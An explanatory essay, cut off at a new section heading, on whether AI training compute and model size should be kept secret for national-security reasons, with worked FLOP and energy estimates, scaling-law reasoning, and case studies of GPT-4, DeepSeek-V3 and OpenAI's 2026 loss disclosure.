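# Secrecy of AI training compute and model size as a national-security question

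## What training compute and parameter counts are, and why they are now withheld

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. The parameter count is the number of adjustable values inside the model. Together they are the usual measures of a model's size. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the early years of these models, developers normally gave the parameter count when they announced a new one, and sometimes the training compute as well, but the companies with the most capable models have since stopped doing so.

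AI companies stopped publishing these figures largely for commercial reasons, and they now hold them as trade secrets, meaning commercially valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Governments also have reasons to care about the figures, because a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date, has military and economic value. A rival state that knew how much computation went into the model, or in which building it was trained, might be able to catch up or choose a target. This raises the question of whether such facts should be state secrets, meaning information whose disclosure a government forbids by law on grounds of national security. The answer depends partly on what the figures measure.

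### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model is, in effect, a very long formula that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The parameters are the numbers in that formula, and they start out random. During training, software feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction with the real continuation, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The software splits the text into tokens, fragments that average somewhat less than a word, and a large model trains on trillions of them. A training run is this process carried out continuously on a cluster of chips, often for weeks or months. It produces a file of trained parameter values, called the weights, and anyone who has a copy of that file has the model.

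Many current models use only some of their parameters at a time. Their designers split part of the network into blocks, and a small routing component picks a few blocks for each token. A model with one trillion parameters might use 100 billion of them, called its active parameters, on any one token. The active parameters determine how much compute training takes, so an estimate based on the total can be ten times too high.

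Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single multiplication or addition. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations performed per second. AI Now Institute's *compute and ai* points out that people use "compute" for the number of calculations, for the chips, or for a whole stack of hardware and software, but "training compute" always means the number of operations. *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, puts the Perceptron of 1958, an early learning machine, at about 700,000 FLOP. The figure for a large language model has 24 or more zeros.

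There is a simple rule for it:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, which is two FLOP. Working backwards through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

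The rule fits pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. It fits reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards successful attempts, less well. This is because generating the attempts uses many operations, and some attempts are never used to update the parameters.

Someone who knows the machines and not the model can take another route:

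training compute = number of chips × maximum speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' maximum speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another, and because large runs break down and restart. An Nvidia H100, a standard training chip of recent years, has a maximum speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format. If 10,000 of them run at 40 per cent utilisation for 1.5 million seconds, a little over 17 days, they perform 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is the same total as before, because both formulas measure the same run.

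Counting operations is usually more accurate than estimating from hardware, according to *Please Report Your Compute*, but the hardware method is often easier for a complicated design. Epoch AI, the research group that keeps the main public database of AI models, also prefers counting operations. The hardware method generally requires a guess about utilisation, according to Epoch's documentation, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. In one of Epoch's examples, a developer discloses a run of 30,000 H100s for 45 days. This comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation, 4.7 × 10²⁵ at 40 per cent and 5.8 × 10²⁵ at 50 per cent. Epoch would call an estimate from such a disclosure "confident", its best grade, and would still allow for an error of a factor of three either way.

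Chips multiplied by hours also give electricity:

energy = number of chips × hours × power per chip

The power per chip has to include the chip's share of servers, networking and cooling, which brings an H100 to very roughly 1.5 kilowatts, about twice what the chip alone can consume. The 17-day run above takes 4.2 million chip-hours and therefore uses about 6.3 million kilowatt-hours. The facility power, which is the electricity a data centre draws at a given moment, is 10,000 × 1.5 kilowatts, or 15 megawatts (MW), during the run.

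Developers rarely publish both compute and energy figures for a model, but one published pair allows a check on the worked example. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) records that the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its model in 2024, along with 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours. At the same efficiency, ten times that compute would need 5.7 to 7.6 million kilowatt-hours, a range that includes the worked example's figure. This single match does not establish a fixed ratio between compute and energy. Newer chips do more operations per kilowatt-hour, and an H100 runs about twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, so the same FLOP total can require quite different amounts of electricity. Epoch AI does not adjust its compute figures for number format.

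Compute figures also depend on what is counted. Epoch's totals cover pretraining and later fine-tuning of the model. *Please Report Your Compute* recommends the final training run as the main figure but acknowledges that adding the earlier experiments would be more rigorous. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want to count nearly everything, including discarded runs, the compute used to make training data, and any "teacher" model whose output helps to train the final one. They object to the guidance of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which would let developers leave out discarded branches. As a cautionary example, they cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its model DeepSeek-V3. They point out that this sum left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger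 model from which V3 learned. A truthful compute figure with similar omissions could also give a rival, or the public, a poor idea of what the model took to build.

### Five things to know about a training run

An outsider could learn any of five things about a training run, which are worth distinguishing because the harm from disclosing each is so different.

The weights are the model itself. A thief who copies the file can run the model with enough chips, without knowing what the training cost. The method is the know-how, which includes the design of the network, the choice and preparation of data, the order of the training stages, and the techniques that raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Employees can remember the method and take it with them when they leave. Scale means the quantities above, from parameters,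 tokens and FLOP to the number of chips and weeks. Place means the site or sites where the chips are. Purpose is what the developer or its customer wants the model for. A commercial assistant and a model for a weapons laboratory could have the same parameter count and draw the same 15 MW.

One kind of information can become public without the others. A compute figure such as 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP includes neither the model's weights nor its training recipe. A planning application for a data centre may give the location and expected power draw without describing the model that will be trained there. A law that simply protected "information about frontier training" would cover all five kinds, although the benefits and drawbacks of protecting each are very different.

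Developers of closed models routinely keep their weights and training methods secret, and both would clearly be valuable to a thief. The case for hiding a model's scale and where it was trained is less certain. The public can infer something about both from prices, response speeds, building permits and power lines, whatever the developer publishes, and it is much less obvious what a rival would gain from knowing them.

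### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI's 2020 paper introducing GPT-3 gave the parameter count (175 billion), the number of training tokens (300 billion) and the total training compute (about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP). The rule of six gives almost the same total: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³. Size was a selling point then, and *Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2023), a survey of this family of models, still describes GPT-3's parameter count, about 100 times its predecessor's, as a key advantage.

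Reporting compute was never universal, though. *Please Report Your Compute* found that none of the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three leading AI conferences in 2021 stated its compute in unambiguous terms such as FLOP. The article attributed this to the difficulty of estimating compute and the lack of any norm for reporting it. Researchers mostly had not bothered to report it. The best-known case of a leading developer deliberately refusing to disclose it came in March 2023.

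OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model's exam results at length but gives no further detail about its design and size, the chips, the amount of training compute, the make-up of the data or the training method. It gives two reasons, neither of which mentions a foreign state: "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The competitive reason is easy to understand, but the report doesn't explain the safety one, so it is not clear which of the listed items OpenAI thought dangerous. It uses the same reasons to justify withholding both scale and method, although a training method might help someone build a hazardous model more than a FLOP total alone would.

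OpenAI said it planned to give more technical details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. The GPT-4 Technical Report contains a good deal about compute, but only in relative terms. One of its main results is that OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by fitting a curve to runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It forecast coding ability from runs with up to a thousandth. The charts plot loss and coding ability against training compute, with GPT-4's compute set to 1. Readers can see the ratios between the runs and the shape of the curve, but they cannot convert the compute values to FLOP without GPT-4's actual compute, which OpenAI withheld.

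Outsiders estimated the missing figures. *Please Report Your Compute* suggested up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which would be nearly 100 times the GPT-3 figure. OpenAI continued to withhold the inputs needed for such estimates. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades developers on openness, gave GPT-4 zero for disclosure of data size in its scoring sheet *OpenAI* (2024), citing the same sentence from the 2023 report. The rule of six cannot be applied without the amount of data.

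### Disclosure at the end of 2026

Those grades come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which since 2023 has scored large AI developers out of 100 on what they tell the public. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Wan and colleagues, who compiled the 2025 edition, found training compute among the most opaque subjects, together with training data and the use and effects of models after release. IBM scored 95, while the AI company xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The large American developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The index team's explanation is that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a high one.

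The drop from 58 to 40 somewhat overstates the change. The team substantially revised its indicators for 2025 and scored several companies for the first time, so the two averages are not fully comparable. Individual cases are firmer evidence of retreat. AI21 Labs disclosed the compute and energy figures above in 2024 but withheld this information in 2025, even though it remained one of the three most open companies in the index. Several companies already had their FLOP totals and hardware details but first disclosed them in 2024, when the university team asked companies to submit their own reports.

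Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, published on 7 December, found no company-reported compute figure for any of the leading models in Epoch AI's data. Half of the models in the wider collection have no figure at all, because researchers could not make even a rough estimate. Most of these gaps are at the frontier, and they include almost every leading model of the past year. Ritchie wants companies to publish their training compute totals, which they already need for reporting to regulators, so that outsiders can tell how much of AI's progress comes from computation and how much from know-how.

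Bachler, Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina write in *AI leaders say they want transparency* (2026), a fuller version of the same argument, that existing estimates may be off by a factor of 30 or more. That matches Epoch's lowest grade, "speculative", for which the 90 per cent range runs from 1/31 of the estimate to 31 times it. A speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore has a range of about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷. The 10,000 chips of the earlier example would need about nine days at the low end and more than 20 years at the high end.

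Three days before Ritchie's article, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the amount. On the assumptions used above, 100,000 H100s drawing 150 MW would take about a month to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish acknowledged that disclosure had a competitive downside but judged the matter too important for continued silence. By the same account, AI laboratories usually keep training compute confidential for competitive reasons.

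The statement sets a ceiling and names no model. The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), reports a clarification that the ceiling includes training after pretraining, which makes it more informative. A reply by the user Vladimir_Nesov points to the word "most". Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP without making the statement false, and those are the models a rival would most like to know about. The statement therefore doesn't change Ritchie's count.

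The companies have disclosed more about related quantities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, but not the total for any one model. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models over time. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, remarking that laboratories rarely share such data. Loss measures how good the pretrained model became, not how many operations its training took. In this respect the 2026 disclosures resemble the GPT-4 charts of 2023.

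Open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models, are a partial exception. They cannot hide the parameter count, because anyone can count the parameters in the file. The network description needed to run the model also shows how many parameters are active. Releasing weights does not make a company open in general. Wan and colleagues found that three of the most influential open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30 out of 100, below the mean for all companies. But outsiders know one of the two factors in the rule of six exactly for open-weight models, and lack only the number of training tokens, which the file does not contain.

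## What a rival could learn from the figures about copying a model and measuring a lead

The simplest argument for withholding a model's training compute is that the figure would help a rival build the same thing. The rival would learn that a certain number of operations was enough, which gives it a target, and could work out a budget by converting the operations into chips, money and time. It could also narrow its search for a good design, because it would know what scale an experienced developer thought worth paying for. A rival might also use the figure to estimate how far behind it is and to work out why. How much it would learn depends on what else it knows, starting with the relation between compute, model size and data.

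### How compute ties parameters to data

By the rule of six, a developer with a fixed amount of compute can only enlarge the model by cutting the data. Developers make this choice with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

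loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can foresee every word of a text. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by limited data. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

At fixed compute the product of N and D is fixed too, and shrinking one penalty enlarges the other. If α and β are equal, the loss is lowest when the two penalties are equal, which gives:

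D / N = (B / A)^(1/α)

Compute does not appear on the right-hand side, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same for a small run and a large one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives α as about 0.35 and B as about 2.85 times A, which makes the ratio 20 tokens per parameter. The finding that α and β are equal comes from experiments and is only approximate. Hoffmann and colleagues analysed their runs in three ways and found that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method.

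If a developer keeps to the 20-to-1 ratio, a rival who knows the compute, the number of parameters or the number of training tokens can calculate the other two. Compute is then 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². Training DeepMind's model Gopher took 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, which by this formula corresponds to 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues spent the same compute on Chinchilla, a model close to the size the formula gives, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent, more than seven points above Gopher.

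Gopher's proportions followed published advice. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues published a scaling law under which a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. The Chinchilla law recommends about 3.2 times as much of each. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, many developers followed the 2020 advice and the published set-up of GPT-3, and trained on roughly 300 billion tokens whatever the size of the model. This is fairly direct evidence that published figures guide other developers' choices, in this case badly. GPT-3 had more than three times as many parameters as the Chinchilla law recommends for its compute, so developers who copied its proportions also made their models too large for their compute.

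Inferring size from compute has since become less reliable, because developers now depart from the 20-to-1 ratio on purpose. A small model trained on more data costs more to train than an equally good larger one but is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Meta reportedly trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the Chinchilla amount, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts frontier models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. The best ratio also depends on data quality. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original study, cites a finding that cleaner data calls for fewer tokens per parameter.

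For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter implies about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. A ratio 100 times higher implies 91 billion parameters and 180 trillion tokens. A rival who knows only the compute is left with a tenfold range for the model's size. If the rival also knows the number of active parameters, it can calculate the number of tokens and the ratio, which is part of the developer's method.

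### DeepSeek-V3, from tokens to megawatts

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known case of a strong developer publishing nearly all of these quantities. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters (37 billion active for each token), 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data, and 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market after the United States restricted exports of the company's best chips in 2022. It does arithmetic about as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

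The rule of six gives the training compute:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A rival can check this compute estimate against the chip-hours. They amount to 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 34 per cent of its maximum of about 10¹⁵ in the 16-bit format. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, in which the maximum is twice as high, and on that basis utilisation was nearer 17 per cent. Somebody who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is impossible in that many chip-hours because each H800 would have had to run at about three times its 8-bit maximum.

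Dividing the chip-hours by 2,048 chips gives 1,301 hours, or 54 days, which agrees with the report's figure of 3.7 days per trillion tokens. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the cluster drew about 3 megawatts and used about 4 million kilowatt-hours.

V3 is also a fair test of how well compute alone predicts a model's design. From 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the Chinchilla ratio, an outsider would have guessed 166 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used 400 tokens per active parameter, so the guess would have been too high for active parameters and too low for tokens, each by a factor of 4.5. This is partly because Hoffmann and colleagues derived the ratio from models that use all their parameters at once.

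The numbers are more useful for budgeting. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, 10²⁶ FLOP would take 81 million chip-hours. A rival with 20,000 such chips would need 169 days and about 30 MW, and would spend about $160 million at the DeepSeek report's rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A rival could use this method to turn the ceiling that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish gave for most of the 2026 Claude models into a purchasing plan. The plan assumes that the rival can keep 20,000 chips as busy as DeepSeek kept 2,048, which is harder with more chips, and that its methods are as good as Anthropic's.

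DeepSeek's quoted cost of $5.576 million is 2.788 million chip-hours at $2 each. Those hours include 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle and 5,000 for the final stages of training. According to the report, the cost excludes earlier research and trial runs on the design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying chips rather than renting them. The 5,000 hours look especially small because the total omits the training of V3's teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

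### What Americans concluded from the disclosure

American specialists almost immediately compared the numbers with ones they knew. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, pointed out that the largest Llama 3 model had taken 30.8 million chip-hours, about 11 times as many as V3, and that V3 looked like the stronger model. He was comparing two public figures, since Meta had published its own. Public alarm came a month later, after DeepSeek released R1. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent, as investors wondered whether good models needed so many expensive chips. Some commentators concluded that American export controls had failed.

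Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for commerce secretary, disagreed at his Senate hearing that week, saying that DeepSeek had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and found ways around the controls. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, some 24 times as many as the cluster in the report. Both figures could be right, because a company can train one model on 2,048 chips and use many more for experiments and for serving customers. Nvidia could also sell the H800 to China legally until October 2023. The disclosed run on one cluster was therefore weak evidence about China's total stock of chips or how DeepSeek had obtained its own.

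In an essay that January, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that V3 fitted an existing trend of falling costs. He supported this by revealing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models DeepSeek claimed to match, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though he declined to give the exact number. Without a figure like this, outsiders could not tell whether DeepSeek was slightly or vastly more efficient than the leading American companies, but those companies could because they knew their own compute. DeepSeek's openness was therefore most informative to its direct competitors, and a similar disclosure by an American company would presumably be most informative to laboratories like DeepSeek.

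### What compute reveals about undisclosed methods

Amodei and Karpathy were both drawing the second kind of inference, about a lead and its causes. Once a model is on sale, anybody can test what it can do. Its training compute is the missing half of a comparison:

efficiency gap = compute the rival would need for the same capability ÷ compute the leader used

A rival with a serious laboratory can use its own scaling curve to estimate how much compute it would need to match the leader's model. Suppose the estimate is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the leader discloses that it used the same amount, the rival's methods are about as good and it mainly lacks chips. If the leader discloses 10²⁶, it has methods or data the rival lacks, which let it use a fifth of the compute. In the first case, the rival's government might buy or smuggle chips and build power stations. In the second, it would do better to fund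 research, recruit the leader's staff or steal from the leader.

McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind the Claude models. If he was right, they had underestimated Anthropic's efficiency by the same factor.

In September 2026, the small American developer Magic published *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, which reports matching the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times fewer operations. Magic put the cost at roughly $0.5 million and the compute at about half that of GPT-3, which would be some 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. It also reported that a run ten times larger outperformed every publicly available open base model on tests of text prediction. A rival could infer from the compute figure that Magic has found something valuable, and roughly how valuable. The figure does not reveal the methods, but a rival might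 decide they are worth stealing.

An efficiency gap also doesn't show where the savings came from. Patel and Han tried to separate the sources by training small models that combined public designs from 2019 to 2025 with public data sets from different years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and the newer designs by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were largely independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44. Patel and Han suspect that clean data matters less for large models, which can absorb a lot of poor text. They also think design research contributed mainly by making very large runs possible, which a ratio of operations does not capture.

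How much compute a technique saves also depends on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers: designs that activate only some parameters might save 10 per cent of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and three-quarters of it at 10²⁵. A rival that learned of a fourfold gap at the frontier could test the right technique on a small cluster, see almost no benefit and discard it.

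All this assumes that the compute figure covers everything that contributed to the model. An analyst who left out V3's teacher model would think V3 was more efficient than it was. Compute used to answer questions can also raise a model's test scores, though it does not count as training. Overlooking either source of compute would lead a rival to credit the leader with secret methods it might not have.

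### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Loss is an intermediate measure between compute and capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reported the figures, proposed that developers use loss to agree on common limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the record gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. His remark is useful evidence of how a leading company sees the matter, since OpenAI was well placed to know what the figures were worth to others.

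The measure is log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores mean that GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40 per cent, and the later model about 47 per cent. OpenAI tests its models on its own source code. One of its staff, quoted in notes titled *GPT 4.5*, called the code a very good test because the company knows that it is not public and so cannot be in the training data.

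Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

A rival could tell from the record that something changed at OpenAI in early 2026, but not how much of the change came from more compute. Under the scaling law, with α and β both at 0.35 and the best balance of parameters and data, the part of the loss above the floor E is proportional to compute to the power −0.175, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it. To lower the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, a developer would need about 5 times the compute if the floor were 0.3, and about 44 times if it were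 0.6. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledged the uncertainty about the floor. The exponents come from ordinary text and might well differ for OpenAI's code.

Even if the floor were known, the result would still be in units of GPT-4's efficiency. A 44-fold improvement could mean 44 times as many operations with the old methods, the same number of operations with methods 44 times as efficient, or some mix of the two. A rival would want to know which, because buying chips can match only the part that comes from more operations.

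This is also central to a dispute about the acceleration. One possibility is that OpenAI has started to discover better training methods much faster, perhaps with the help of its own models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on LessWrong, suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then solved the problem in 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and spent compute that it already had. If so, the steep line is a delayed catch-up and need not continue. A competitor trying to predict OpenAI's position in 2027 would make very different forecasts depending on which explanation is right. Knowing the training compute for each of the 13 models would help greatly in deciding between them. Raschka asked for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would provide this information.

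Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability, which limits what a rival can learn about a lead from the record. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss is independent of that later stage. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the later stage's importance among open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75 per cent.

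The mismatch appears in the acceleration too, since the loss record departs from its earlier trend in 2026 but two broader indices of capability do not, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), which reviews the post, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change after GPT-4 in how its software splits text into tokens. OpenAI also concedes that the test set is small.

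The loss record nonetheless gave competitors information that would have helped them choose what to build. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses. Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. In 2024 a rival could easily have assumed that OpenAI was pulling ahead with ever bigger pretraining runs, and used its chips to try to match them. A rival that had seen the loss record would have had reason not to, even though the record discloses no FLOP totals. But most of this information was out of date by the time OpenAI published it.

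### One rival with the number, another with the method

A thought experiment can separate the value of the compute figure from the value of the method. A leading developer has trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, using methods ten times as efficient as anyone else's. Two rival states each have 20,000 chips that run as fast as DeepSeek's did. A spy gives one state only the compute figure, and gives the other the complete training method, including how to prepare the data, but no indication of scale.

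The compute-only rival can plan a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and finish it in 169 days. Its model will be about as good as one the leader could have trained with a tenth of the compute. To match the leader, it would need 10²⁷ FLOP, which would occupy its chips for more than four and a half years. If the rival has run enough experiments of its own to know how good a model 10²⁶ FLOP normally produces, it can infer from the figure how large the gap in methods is, but it cannot infer the methods themselves.

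The method-only rival can work out how large a model it needs. It trains a series of small models with the stolen method, plots loss against compute and extends the curve until the predicted model is good enough. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss this way from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A run with a ten-thousandth of the full model's compute would take this rival about 24 minutes. It would then train the full model in the same 169 days and roughly equal the leader.

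The comparison undervalues the compute figure a little, since real methods are hard to separate from scale. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers get the best results when they match the learning-rate schedule, which controls how strongly each batch of text changes the parameters, to the total number of tokens. A stolen configuration file would therefore probably reveal the scale. And if Davidson is right about techniques that help only in large runs, a rival that had the method without the scale could misjudge its value from small experiments. But these complications mostly mean that a thief who gets the method tends to get the scale too, whereas learning the scale does not tend to reveal the method.

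Larsen and colleagues raise a related danger when they discuss limits on loss. A developer that keeps improving its methods but holds back from large training runs accumulates unused discoveries, and anyone who steals them can move ahead quickly. The developer's published compute might stay modest during this time. A government that protected only the size of training runs would leave the more valuable secret, the unused methods, unprotected.

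Sceptics can go further and argue that the figures hardly matter, because rivals lack chips and know-how, which a FLOP total would not give them. DeepSeek's record supports this view. The company reported performance comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published the compute of those models. A capable laboratory can do small runs of its own to work out how best to use its chips, and the answer depends far more on its own methods than on the leader's total.

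The argument that exact figures would help a rival is strongest when the rival has few chips. Hoffmann and colleagues observe that it is typically feasible to train a model of the largest size only once. A state that can manage one such run a year loses a great deal if it picks the wrong scale, and outside estimates for recent frontier models may be off by a factor of 30. With an exact figure, the state would know whether matching the leader would take months or decades. A state with few chips also has more reason to find out whether more chips would help at all.

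The reply is persuasive about planning and measuring a lead, but I would not extend it to copying, because even a state that chose the perfect scale would still have to discover the methods.

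## How outsiders estimate the size of a model that is kept secret

When a developer sells access to a model but withholds its parameter count, customers can still see its price, time its answers and test what it knows. Outsiders make black-box estimates of the model's size from one or more of these alone. For models whose size is public, the better methods usually give estimates within a factor of two or three of the true size.

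An estimate of a model's active parameters that is accurate only to within a factor of three is too coarse for working out its design. The number of training tokens per active parameter equals the training compute divided by six times the square of the number of active parameters, so a rival who knew the compute exactly would still know that ratio only to within a factor of nine. But the estimate is precise enough to tell a model of 100 billion parameters from one of 2 trillion, and in that sense the rough size of a commercial model is hardly secret.

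### Price and speed

To write one token, the chips running a model must read its active parameters from memory and do about two operations with each. Both take time, so a model's speed and price limit how large it can be. Suppose a company serves a model on eight Nvidia H200s, each of which can read 4.8 trillion bytes per second. If a user receives 100 tokens per second, the chips can read at most 384 billion bytes per token. At one byte per parameter, the model has at most 384 billion active parameters.

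Price gives a much looser ceiling on model size. If an H200 chip costs $3 an hour, a price of $10 per million tokens pays for 3.3 chip-hours. At maximum speed, the chip could do the arithmetic to generate those million tokens in that time with a model of 6 trillion active parameters. Chips that generate text spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, so the real limit is far lower, by an amount that depends on how many customers' requests the company processes together.

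*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimates model sizes from both serving speed and price. In December 2024, OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. The earlier GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil calculated how fast and at what cost H200 GPUs could serve GPT-4 and hypothetical smaller versions of it. GPT-4o's speed and price fit a version about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion total parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran at about 60 tokens per second and cost $15, which led to an estimate of around 400 billion.

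Erdil warned that the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of two. Outsiders cannot see most of what goes into such a calculation. A company could make the same model faster by using 16 chips instead of eight, storing each parameter in half a byte, or producing several tokens each time the chips read the parameters. Its profit might be half the price or four-fifths, which would put the implied cost at $5 or $2 per million tokens. When the chips handle many requests at once, different tokens need different blocks of the network, so the chips read nearly all the parameters, and the speed depends on the total number as well as the active number. Erdil's calculation also starts from 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, a number OpenAI did not give in its report on the model. If that number is wrong, the estimate for GPT-4o is wrong in proportion.

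Even so, the conclusion that leading models had shrunk nearly tenfold since GPT-4 was useful, and no leading company had announced it. By checking listed prices and timing the models' responses, a rival could have learned in 2024 part of what OpenAI's loss record revealed two years later.

### Recall of rare facts

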